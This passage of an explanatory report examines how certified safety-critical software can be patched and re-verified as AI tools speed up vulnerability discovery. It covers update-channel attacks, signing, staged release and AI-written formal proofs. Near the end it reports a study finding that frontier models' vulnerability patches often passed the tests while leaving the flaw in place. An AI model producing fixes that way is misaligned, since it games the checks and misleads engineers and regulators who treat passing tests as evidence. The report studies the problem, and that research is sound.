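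More general US advice is similar. As Huff and colleagues summarise it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells plants to weigh security against safety and continuous operation, use several layers of protection and manage changes carefully. CISA tells them to keep an inventory of their equipment, deal with the greatest risks first and use compensating controls where they cannot patch immediately. ICS-CERT adds that plants should analyse the effects of a protection before installing it. For example, a filter that delays a genuine shutdown command could be more dangerous than the flaw it is meant to guard against.

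Manufacturers often suggest no alternative to patching. Huff and colleagues studied the 1,391 flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities as of 1 August 2025. Eight analysts looked for a patch and any alternative to it. For 70.4% of the flaws, the manufacturer's advisory included no alternative, and another 11.3% had no advisory at all. For 5%, the advice was too general to apply. Only 13.4% came with a specific measure that a plant could use instead of patching.

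The study mostly covers the software around controllers. Only two entries were classed as industrial control software, while operating systems made up about a quarter of the catalogue. A language model sorted the products into categories, and the study used these to estimate that 65.4% could plausibly be found in plants. Of the flaws in that group, 73.6% could be exploited without anybody at the plant clicking on anything. The analysts agreed less often about alternative remedies than about some other questions, probably because the information was hard to find on manufacturers' websites. The 13.4% figure is therefore rough.

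The researchers then worked out 252 measures of their own for 198 of the flaws, most commonly network separation. They rated how well each measure should work but did not test any on real equipment. A plant without advice from the manufacturer can probably find some protection, but it may have to prove for itself that it works.

### The Rockwell flaw without a patch

In February 2021, Rockwell Automation disclosed that someone with network access to its Logix controllers could change their settings or programs. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021) lists GuardLogix, the company's safety controllers, among the affected products. Rockwell "has determined that this vulnerability cannot be mitigated with a patch". CISA's *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers (Update A)* reports the same conclusion and gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

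Rockwell's advisory, last revised in March 2026, lists the flaw as not corrected, but it also states that CIP Security, a way of authenticating connections to a controller, "remediates this vulnerability" when properly deployed. Both statements can be true if no software update can repair the old connection method, but a plant can replace it with CIP Security, which only some controller models support.

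| Controllers | Measures Rockwell lists for the model |
|---|---|
| ControlLogix 5580 and 5590, recent versions | Switch in "Run" position, or authenticated connections |
| ControlLogix 5570, recent versions | Switch in "Run" position, or an added module that authenticates connections |
| CompactLogix 5370 and 5380 | Switch in "Run" position, or a separate device that authenticates connections |
| GuardLogix safety controllers and several older models | Switch in "Run" position |
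| SoftLogix 5800 | No additional measure; follow the network design guide |

Rockwell advises all owners to separate their networks and watch for unexpected changes. It lists a switch as the only additional measure specifically for the safety controllers.

On 5 March 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* reports that federal agencies had until 26 March to address it. A plant can turn a switch or tighten a firewall in three weeks, but recertification takes far longer. Public confirmation of attacks came five years after the disclosure, so a plant that relied on the lack of known attacks would have had little time to act.

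### What isolation depends on

Triton and the Rockwell flaw both support the view that isolation makes slow patching tolerable. An attacker who cannot reach a controller cannot exploit its flaws, however long they go unpatched. The opposing view is that isolation leaves the plant relying on firewalls and other network equipment, which have flaws too. Firewalls and network gateways are prominent among the exploited products that Huff and colleagues counted. TÜV Rheinland's *Revision List* for a complete Triconex system includes a firewall and network switches, so the system's security certificate also depends on them.

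But moving the trust to a firewall can help, because a plant can usually update a firewall faster than a safety controller. The Triconex list also lets the owner substitute any equivalent certified firewall. Suppose people find four usable flaws a year in the firewall and four in the controller behind it. The owner patches the firewall in two weeks, and the controller's exposure time is 33 months. By Little's law, the controller has 11 open flaws on average and the firewall has 0.15. If discoveries come at random, the firewall has an open flaw about one day in seven. If the owner adds a second firewall from another maker and the two firewalls' flaws are unrelated, both have open flaws only about one day in 50.

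AI vulnerability discovery weakens this advantage. If AI tools find ten times as many flaws in the firewalls, each firewall has an open flaw on 78% of days, and both have one on about 61%. The owner would have to patch within a day and a half to restore the original figures. These numbers are optimistic, because the two weeks begin when the defenders learn of a flaw, and an attacker may have found it earlier.

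Barriers that depend less on software should hold up better. A data diode physically carries data in only one direction, so a plant can send readings out without letting commands in. It cannot protect a connection that engineers use to change the controller. A key switch can help protect that connection, but a switch that physically cuts the circuit gives more protection than one that the controller's software only reads.

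All of these measures can fail if the plant has an unrecorded connection or a technician plugs in an infected laptop. Huff and colleagues note that most organisations struggle to keep a complete inventory of their industrial equipment. The attacks on Siemens controllers in August 2026 succeeded partly because plants had left the controllers exposed to the internet. Slow patching is therefore a reasonable risk for an owner who knows every route to the controller and patches the barriers within days, but many owners probably do not meet these conditions.

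## Whether faster updating creates more risk than it removes

Isolating a controller gives its owner more time to correct a flaw but does not remove it, so an owner who may not know every route to the equipment has good reason to want corrections sooner. Faster updating also carries risks, because a hurried correction can introduce a new defect, and an attacker who takes over the update channel (the people, servers, keys and tools through which new software reaches a device) may be able to reach every device at once.

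These dangers come from speeding up different steps. Shortening the nine months of testing and approval in the controller example makes a defect more likely but gives attackers no new route. They gain one if the manufacturer starts sending software to controllers over the internet, however thoroughly engineers test each version. A plant could therefore have quick approvals and avoid opening that route by loading its software by hand.

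### Attacks through update channels

| Incident | What the attackers controlled | Reach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Updates to a Ukrainian accounting program | Companies in Ukraine, then in many other countries | Destroyed data; about $10 billion in damage, by a US government estimate |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The system that built a network-management program | About 18,000 customers received the false update | Espionage, including at nine US federal agencies |
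| Viasat, 2022 | The network that managed satellite modems | Tens of thousands of modems | Loss of internet service in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
| Notepad++, disclosed 2026 | A server that hosted the text editor's website | A few selected users | Intrusions, apparently for espionage |
| cPGuard, 2026 | Storage for a security program's updates | About 2,950 web servers | Theft of password data and access keys |

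NotPetya reached its first victims through a software update and then spread by itself through company networks, so the update channel accounts for only part of the damage. In the SolarWinds case, the attackers inserted their code before the company signed the software, so customers received a malicious program with a genuine signature. Nobody discovered this for about nine months.

The attack on Viasat on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions* reports that it also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The attackers used legitimate management commands, not a false update, to overwrite the modems' memory, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive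 Viasat attack*. Viasat and its supplier shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems because that was faster than restoring the old ones.

The attackers who hijacked Notepad++ updates selected their victims. Notepad++ (2026) disclosed on 2 February that they had intercepted and redirected update traffic. Google dates the compromise to June through December 2025 and describes the few supply-chain cases it identified around that time as mostly espionage against deliberately limited targets. One security researcher knew of three affected organisations, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*.

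In 2026, the FBI warned that a group called TeamPCP had pushed malicious updates to widely used developer tools through trusted channels. In October, The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) reported that attackers had altered a backup program's update files for only five to ten minutes at a time.

In the November attack on cPGuard, about ten hours passed between the attacker's first probe and the false update, according to *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026). OPSSHIELD, which makes cPGuard, attributes this speed to attackers' use of AI tools. It infers this from the timing, though, and a well-prepared attacker without AI might have been as fast.

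These cases show that an attack through an update channel can reach thousands of machines in little more than an hour, or go unnoticed for months. They can't show how often such attacks happen, because nobody has counted how many channels operated safely over the same years.

### Industrial and medical equipment

There seems to be no public case of attackers sending false software to certified safety equipment through its manufacturer's update channel. The Triton attackers put malware on safety controllers, but they did so from inside the plant's network.

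On 29 December 2025, attackers entered the networks of at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and loaded corrupted firmware, the software built into a device, onto controllers at most of them. They did not need the manufacturer's servers, because they could use each controller's own update function. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the grid companies lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, although the farms kept generating electricity.

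The manufacturer had introduced a check that would reject firmware without a valid signature, but owners had to switch it on. None of the affected controllers that supported the check had it on. Three of the four firmware versions in use were too old to include it, so slow updating was part of the problem. Even with the check on, an attacker could have bypassed it through a vulnerability that a later version fixed. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* relays advice to prioritize updates that let devices verify their firmware.

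Medtronic once closed an unsafe channel for updating its programmers, the machines clinics use to adjust implanted heart devices. The programmers could download software over the internet without properly verifying the connection. In October 2018, the FDA approved an update that cut the affected programmers off from the download network (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*). Company representatives could still install software from a USB drive, which was slower. The FDA has not confirmed any patient injuries from the 18 cybersecurity problems it announced between 2013 and January 2025.

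### Signatures and separate keys

A digital signature lets a device check who approved a piece of software and whether anyone has changed it since. The manufacturer creates the signature with a private key, and the device checks it with a matching public key installed at the factory. ENISA's draft advisory on update mechanisms (2026) recommends that devices rely on this check and treat download servers as untrusted. An attacker who takes over a server can still withhold updates but cannot forge them.

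Signing updates moves the risk to the private key. The Update Framework, a published design for update systems, reduces that risk by giving keys separate roles. A root key approves the other keys and can stay offline. Other keys approve the software itself, keep the lists of available files consistent, and confirm that the newest list is current. The key that confirms the list is current has to be online, which makes it easier to steal, but a thief could not use it to approve new software.

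The design can also require several keys for one decision, and The Update Framework lists limiting the damage from stolen keys among its goals. Suppose each key has a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen in a year, an invented figure. If one key can approve software, the yearly risk is 1 in 100. If approval needs any two of three keys, and thefts are independent, the risk falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. Keeping all three keys on the same computer would remove almost all of this benefit, because one intrusion could expose them all.

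Lists of available software also expire, so an attacker can't hide a fix by continuing to show devices an old list. This suits equipment that is always connected, but the owner of a controller that has been offline for a year would have to load a fresh list before the controller would accept any software.

Uptane adapts the approach to road vehicles, which contain many computers from different suppliers. One repository lists all the approved software, and the manufacturer can keep its signing keys offline. A second, online repository selects the software for each car to install. The car's more capable computers install a file only if both repositories agree. An attacker who controls only the online repository can therefore make these computers install the wrong approved software, which may still be dangerous, but not the attacker's own software. Simpler computers may check only the online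 repository's instructions, so they have less protection. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect their update process but does not prescribe Uptane.

### Signed software for aircraft

Aircraft software arrives as loadable parts, each with a part number like a physical component. The industry standard ARINC 665 defines their format and includes checksums, which detect accidental damage to a file. Checksums do not protect against someone who deliberately changes the file and calculates a new checksum, so newer aircraft such as the Boeing 787 also use digital signatures. ARINC 835 gives guidance on these signatures.

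The airline's ground system checks the manufacturer's signature, and in some arrangements the airline adds its own. A technician then loads the software part while the aircraft is on the ground and confirms that its part number is on the list approved for that aircraft. Older aircraft rely more on checksums and on controlling who handles the disks.

Because people carry out these steps, someone who hijacks a manufacturer's server cannot change a fleet directly. The protection is weaker if the attacker can also get a false part signed and send airlines a convincing instruction to load it. The A320 reversal showed that airlines can act on a loading instruction across hundreds of aircraft overnight.

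### The CrowdStrike failure and staged release

Signatures do not protect against the manufacturer's own mistakes. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon program for Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes it as a configuration update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. About 8.5 million devices crashed, disrupting hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

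A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let the faulty file through. Some customers had stayed on an older version of Falcon to avoid new defects, but they received the file too, because the version setting did not cover configuration data. Certified aircraft software has less of this problem, since DO-178C requires engineers to verify data files that affect how a program behaves. A fast route for "data only" changes could bring the problem back.

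According to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), CrowdStrike later added tests and more deployment stages. In a staged release, the manufacturer updates a few devices first and continues only if they work. Staging would probably have limited the July failure to a small share of the computers, because the crashes were immediate and obvious.

Updating a small group first is much less likely to catch rare defects. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 controllers and tests an update on 100 of them for a week, which gives 700 controller-days of operation. A defect that stops a controller once in 100 days on average will almost certainly appear. The chance falls to about 50% for a defect that stops a controller once in 1,000 days, and to 7% for once in 10,000 days. Yet after the full release, the rarest of these defects would still stop about one controller a day.

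Staging also creates risk when the update fixes a vulnerability, because attackers can study the corrected version to find the flaw while most devices still run the old one. AI tools that are good at turning known flaws into working attacks leave less time to update those devices, so a month-long staged release that may be safe for a new feature could be dangerous for an urgent fix.

### Which attacks the defences would have stopped

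| Attack | Signature check | Separate keys | Rollback protection | Staged or delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Probably not | Probably not | No | Unlikely, as the malicious code stayed hidden for weeks |
| SolarWinds | No | No | No | Unlikely, as it stayed hidden for months |
| Viasat | Not if it covered only updates | Only if commands also needed several approvals | No | A limit on modems per command could have reduced the reach |
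| Notepad++ | Yes, if complete | Not needed | No | Little effect on selected victims |
| cPGuard | Yes, unless the attacker could also sign | Yes, unless the attacker had enough keys | No | A day's delay would probably have been enough |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Yes, if switched on and free of the bypass flaw | Not needed | No | No, as the attackers loaded the firmware themselves |

Signatures are least effective against attacks like NotPetya and SolarWinds. Investigators thought the NotPetya attackers had access to the accounting program's source code, in which case they could have made their changes before anyone signed the program. ENISA recommends defending against this kind of attack with controlled build systems and signed records that link each released file to its source code. A second team could also build the program independently and compare the results.

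Certification at Level A requires engineers to verify any machine code that they cannot trace directly to the source code. This gives them a chance to notice inserted code, if they examine the same file they release. A manufacturer that shortened these checks to release fixes faster would be less likely to notice it.

A short delay before installing updates protects against brief hijackings with unusually little downside. According to OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026), the company detected the attack within 12 hours, so a server that waited a day before installing new versions would probably have avoided it. One more day would add little to the exposure time of a certified controller that is already exposed for fourteen months.

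### Rollback protection and emergency reversal

Rollback protection would have stopped none of the attacks in the table. It prevents an attacker from installing an old version that the manufacturer signed in order to exploit a flaw that later versions fixed. The device stores a number that can only increase and refuses any software with a lower one. AI discovery makes this protection more valuable because each old flaw that a tool finds makes signed copies of every affected version useful to attackers.

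The A320 reversal depended on doing exactly what rollback protection forbids. A strict counter would have refused the earlier version.

Keeping the security counter separate from the version number can reduce the conflict. Suppose versions 5 and 6 of a program both have security number 2. Version 7 fixes a dangerous vulnerability, so the manufacturer gives it security number 3. An airline could go back from 6 to 5 but not from 7 to 6. The manufacturer could also wait to raise the counter until version 7 had worked in service for, say, a month. During that month, both the airline and an attacker could restore version 6.

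ENISA would allow older versions if a controlled process explicitly permits them. For an aircraft, the permission could cover one version and one group of aircraft, expire after a few weeks, and need signatures from the manufacturer and the airline. Alternatively, the manufacturer could prepare a copy of the old software with a higher version number and get it approved in advance. The program would behave the same, so most of the earlier evidence should still apply.

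None of these methods helps much if version 7 has a dangerous defect, because the authority would then have to choose between that defect and the old vulnerability.

### When to update early

A manufacturer faces a similar comparison each time it considers releasing a correction before full testing. An early update is worthwhile when the attack harm it avoids exceeds the expected harm from a less-tested change:

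a × t × H > d × D

Here, a is the monthly chance of a harmful attack through the flaw, t is the number of months saved, and H is the harm such an attack would do. The extra chance of a harmful defect from the reduced testing is d, and D is the harm that defect would do.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Full testing and approval take nine months and a shortened route takes two, so the shortened route delivers an update seven months earlier. A successful attack would cause €100 million of harm and a serious defect €50 million.

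| Situation | Monthly chance of attack | Attack harm avoided | Extra chance of defect | Expected defect harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | €0.7 million | 2% | €1 million | Test fully |
| AI tools make attacks ten times likelier | 1% | €7 million | 2% | €1 million | Update early |
| The same, but isolation stops 95% of attacks | 0.05% | €0.35 million | 2% | €1 million | Test fully |
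| Starting point, with AI-assisted testing that catches three-quarters of the extra defects | 0.1% | €0.7 million | 0.5% | €0.25 million | Update early |

The choice changes at a monthly attack chance of about 0.14%, close to the starting point. Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack on a particular controller that precisely, so the rule is clear only when one side is much larger than the other. The rule also explains why two owners of the same model of controller could reasonably choose differently if only one has isolated it well.

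AI discovery raises the risk of leaving a flaw unpatched because it makes an attacker more likely to know about it. The risk that an update introduces new defects may fall if AI tools can run the old and new versions side by side on millions of inputs and report every difference the engineers did not intend. But if the same model writes the correction and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both. There seems to be no public measurement of how many extra defects AI-assisted testing would catch in certified software.

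A manufacturer usually can't apply the rule alone. The DO-178C objectives for a Level A program are the same however urgent the correction is, so the authority would have to agree to any shorter process. The authority would also have to consider who would suffer each kind of harm, because a defect might reduce the plant's production while an attack could injure its neighbours.

The rule assumes an existing update channel. A manufacturer that wants to build a faster one also has to count the risk that it will be hijacked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automatic updates to 10,000 controllers would avoid €3 million of attack harm a year, and that a hijacked channel could do €2 billion of harm. If the yearly chance of a hijacking is 1 in 1,000, its expected cost is €2 million and the channel is worth having. At 1 in 500, the expected cost is €4 million, which exceeds the harm avoided.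 AI tools could raise both the harm that updates avoid and the chance of a hijacking, since they find flaws in controllers and in update servers. Requiring each plant to approve an installation would reduce the harm from a hijacking but delay updates somewhat.

### The pacemaker update of 2017

The firmware security update that the FDA approved for Abbott pacemakers in August 2017 came with published failure rates. The FDA approved it after confirming that an intruder could alter the pacemakers' settings. The problem affected 465,000 devices in the United States, with no known reports of harm to patients.

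CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces the FDA's notice, which gives malfunction rates from the manufacturer's earlier updates. The update was incomplete and the device reloaded its old firmware in 0.161% of cases, the device lost its settings in 0.023%, and it stopped working completely in 0.003%. At these rates, updating all 465,000 patients' devices would have left about 750 with the old firmware, 107 without their settings and 14 not working at all.

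If an attack and a complete failure were equally harmful, the update would make sense for a patient whose chance of being attacked over the device's remaining life was above 3 in 100,000. The real threshold was probably lower, because a failure during the update would happen with medical staff present, while an attack could happen anywhere. For patients who depended on their pacemakers, the FDA advised clinics to consider doing the update where temporary pacing was readily available.

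*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* describes a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, and none had a pacing failure. This is reassuring about common problems, but if complete failures occur in 0.003% of updates, researchers would need to follow about 100,000 updated patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

Patients could not get the update at home; a clinician had to install it in person, which took about three minutes. An attacker who took over the manufacturer's servers therefore could not have used this route to change every pacemaker at once. Requiring a visit also slowed the correction, but the FDA accepted the delay and advised patients and doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit.

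## Whether safety evidence can be renewed at the pace of discovery

Manufacturers would rarely have to choose between a quick correction and a tested one if they could produce the assurance evidence in days. In the controller example, if AI tools found flaws ten times as fast, the exposure time would have to fall from fourteen months to about six weeks to keep the number of open flaws the same. Engineers can produce the evidence faster by repeating less of the work, automating record-keeping, or replacing some tests with mathematical proofs, which AI models have recently become good at writing.

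### Repeating less of the evidence

| Method | Work it saves | Maturity | Acceptance by authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving partitions separately | Evidence for unchanged programs on the same computer | Routine in airliners | Yes, with FAA and EASA guidance |
| Rerunning only the affected tests | Tests that the change cannot influence | Routine | Yes, if the change impact analysis justifies it |
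| Recording evidence automatically | Assembling and updating records by hand | Single tools are routine, but complete systems are research prototypes | Yes for single tools; no known public case for a complete system |

Many aircraft computers run several programs. The operating system gives each one a partition, a fixed share of memory and processor time that no other program can use. Suppose a program that reads incoming messages may run for 2 milliseconds in every 20, and needs 1.6. If a security fix raises the time it needs to 1.8, the program still fits, so engineers can keep the safety evidence for the cockpit display that shares the computer. If the fix raises it to 2.1, they have to change the schedule and look at every program again.

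Partitions are harder to enforce on multicore processors, because programs on different cores compete for the same memory and can slow each other down. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills Software, which sells a partitioned operating system, called this "not a problem that you can test your way out of" in *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (Military Embedded Systems, 2021). The FAA and EASA have since issued guidance on such processors. A flaw in the operating system is worse, because every partition depends on that system.

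Choosing which tests to repeat may save less time than it seems. Suppose a program has 20,000 automated tests of 30 seconds each. One test rig can run them all in a week, and ten rigs can do it in 17 hours. Running them all is then safer than relying on a judgement about what a software change affects. Most of the delay comes from work a rig cannot do, such as writing new tests, finding out why one failed, and reviewing code. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes most of the cost of automotive certification to engineering work such as failure analysis, documentation and audits, though its cost model has not yet been checked against industrial data.

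The Evidential Tool Bus is a research system for keeping records of safety evidence up to date. Rushby proposed it in 2005, and colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California, built versions of it. Engineers write rules for what supports a claim, for example that a program is verified if every requirement has a passing test and every line of code has a requirement. They connect their testing and analysis tools to the bus, which records the claim, the tool and the exact files examined for each result. If a programmer changes a file, the bus can identify every claim that rested on the old version and rerun the tools that might re-establish those claims. It can't rerun a person's review, so a claim that depends on one stays open until somebody reviews the new version.

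Some ordinary software projects already renew some of their verification evidence automatically. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes four verification tools that run automatically as programmers change the Rust programming language's standard library. Another tool generated 16,748 checks of individual functions, and the library passed 11,970 of them, or 71%. In a certified product, somebody would have to deal with the other 4,778.

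In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) at the German research institute fortiss want something similar for military equipment, whose hardware lasts for decades while its software may have to change within days. Under their plan, incremental certification, in which an authority examines only what has changed, will not be demonstrated until 2027–2029.

### Formal verification and DO-333

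Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets a specification. A test gives the result for one input, while a proof covers every input that satisfies the stated conditions.

DO-333, a supplement that RTCA and EUROCAE published with DO-178C, lets aircraft manufacturers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The FAA and EASA recognise it. The applicant must justify every assumption and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. Because structural coverage measures tests, an applicant who relies on proofs must show in another way that the proofs cover every requirement and that all the code traces to a requirement. The applicant must still run some tests on the real computer, because the proof concerns a model of that computer.

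Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for the A380, before DO-333 existed. The method stayed rare mainly because it was expensive. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). It has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), and the proof took 20 person-years, or about one working day for every two lines of code verified. Writing the kernel itself took about two person-years, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026).

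### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs, so developers need ways to prove that code has none.

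The project started from small test programs that the libraries' developers had already written for fuzzing. Each one passes arbitrary data to the library. Lim and colleagues explain that the project compiled each library and its test program into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, with extra checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. Software generated the statement to prove, Claude wrote the proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepted or rejected it. When Claude found a real bug, it corrected the library and proved the corrected version. It found hundreds of bugs this way, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes could trigger.

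The theorems cover 239 test programs and every input smaller than 64 MB. For any such input, the program finishes normally, without an invalid memory access or a failed internal check. This depends on three assumptions:

- the test program and the theorem express what "correct" should mean
- the mathematical model of the processor and of a single-threaded Linux program matches reality
- Rocq and the computer it runs on work properly

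Nobody wrote a specification by hand, and the proofs, typically about 600,000 lines each, needed essentially no human review. People still had to build the models and the rest of the system, and Claude's corrections to the libraries required an audit. The project has released proofs for 32 of the libraries, and anyone can check them.

The fall from 20 person-years therefore compares different kinds of proof. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification describes, while most of the new proofs show that a library does not crash when a program uses it in one particular way. Lim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented library for reading data. The test program reads from a source once, which the proof correctly shows is safe. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source reads 16 bytes past its end.

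They examined 29 of the libraries and found that the original test programs used only 22% of the available functions on average. They wrote broader test programs that use 89%, but these are harder to prove, and they have left the proofs as an open challenge. Claude did prove more in at least one case. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the published specification.

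A flight computer would need a different theorem. It runs continuously, often handles several tasks at once, and has to respond on time. A program can satisfy the no-crash theorem and still respond too late. A flight computer probably doesn't use a RISC-V processor either, but proofs are already extending to other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs.

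Proofs could also help before a product goes on sale. If a manufacturer proves that a controller has no memory errors, attackers' tools have fewer flaws to find. This lowers the discovery rate in Little's law but does not change the exposure time. Galois, which sells formal verification, says in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that security may eventually stop depending on a race to patch. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines the safer place to start. Components that many certified products share would be natural candidates.

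### A safe parser and a forged message

A parser is the part of a program that interprets incoming data. Klaus (2026) explains in *Hardening Linux's C Code* that parsers are popular choices for verification because they handle data from untrusted sources.

Suppose a cockpit computer receives text messages. The first byte of each message gives the length of the text, and the computer has set aside 64 bytes to hold it. The parser rejects a message if the stated length exceeds either 64 or the number of bytes that actually arrived. A proof checker can then confirm this theorem:

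for every message, the parser reads and writes only inside the memory set aside for it

Now an attacker sends a false clearance cancellation of 20 characters, with the correct length. The parser reads all 20, stays inside its memory and shows the message to the pilots. The theorem is still true. To exclude the attack, the manufacturer needs a different one:

for every message, if the parser accepts it, an authorised sender sent it

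This is false of the existing parser, so no one can prove it. Before anyone could, the manufacturer would have to add a check of the sender's digital signature, and air traffic control would have to start signing its messages.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that logic bugs break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of finding these bugs with AI models, and the simplest worked best. AI tools may therefore keep finding flaws in software even after a proof that it cannot crash.

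Researchers can prove claims about who sent a message if somebody specifies the property to be proved. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved authentication and secrecy for the library behind the Signal messaging app, down to the machine code. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents wrote the proofs. Proofs like these still depend on senders keeping their keys secret.

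| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proofs show | The kernel does what its specification describes | 239 test programs never crash | Messages are authentic and secret |
| Human work | About 20 person-years of proof | No specification written by hand | Guiding and approving the specifications |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million | About 6.5 million |

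The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. Trusted parts can fail, as the blogger kirancodes found by having a Claude agent test a compression program with a complete proof of correctness. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory flaws in the proved code but found one in the runtime, the underlying software layer whose correctness the proof relies on.

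### Tool qualification

DO-330, another companion to the aviation standard DO-178C, describes tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for the work it replaces. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the errors the tool could make.

| Tool | Worst result of an error | Level for DAL A software |
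|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software, such as a code generator | Inserts a flaw | TQL-1 |
| Checks the software, and the applicant skips other work as a result | Misses a flaw | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software and replaces only that check | Misses a flaw | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is about as demanding as DO-178C at Level A. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to define what the tool must do and show that it does.

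Suppose an AI model writes the tests and review records for a corrected display. If an engineer verifies all of them, the model needs no qualification, but the work can go only as fast as the engineer reads. If nobody verifies them all, the applicant has to qualify the model. It is hard to see how, because a model's behaviour doesn't trace back to written requirements, it may give different answers to the same question, and each new version would need qualifying again. Andreasyan and colleagues consider the risk of invented content "unacceptable" when a language model works alone on certification evidence. They propose having the model draw on a database that links requirements, code and tests, but they have not tested the idea.

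An AI that writes proofs avoids most of this problem, because a proof checker verifies its output. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense along the way, because the checker, a small program, rejects any proof with a step that does not follow. The applicant would qualify the checker, which can stay the same while the models change. A proof about machine code also removes the need to trust the compiler for whatever the proof covers. That could save a lot, since Andreasyan and colleagues call the qualification of compilers and related tools one of the most significant and least discussed costs of certification.

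There seems to be no public case of an authority accepting an AI-written proof for certified aircraft software. DO-333's conditions concern the soundness of the method and its assumptions, so an applicant could argue that who wrote the proof doesn't matter.

### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes a correction, its tests and its review, one misunderstanding can affect all three. Suppose 5% of the model's corrections are wrong. Independent tests that catch nine out of ten of these would reduce that to 0.5%, but tests based on the same misunderstanding might catch hardly any. DO-178C's rules on independent checking were written with people in mind, and two copies of one model are arguably less independent than two engineers at the same company.

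In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to fix six serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom removed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved, and they often added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models may do better, but this kind of failure is particularly bad for certification, where a passed test counts as evidence.

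Different methods miss different flaws. A proof checker does not share an AI model's assumptions about the code. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of the company's blockchain software revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. Older methods also help. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares an AI tool with a conventional fuzzer, both of which Google uses on part of its Chrome browser. Over six months, the AI tool found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37. Groß gives two estimates of the overlap, 25% and about 60%. Even at 60%, each tool missed many flaws that the other could find.

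This reply does not cover the specification, because no checker can confirm that it describes what people want. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider specification and modelling the new bottleneck. Mathematicians have met the same difficulty. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. The proof checker Lean verified the formal proof, but Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models compared it with the printed version. Lean can't make that comparison, so a misreading shared by the models could go unnoticed.

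A manufacturer can reduce the risk by having its own engineers, or a model from another company, write the specification. Engineers can also put known flaws back into the code and confirm that the proof then fails.

### Steps that stay slow

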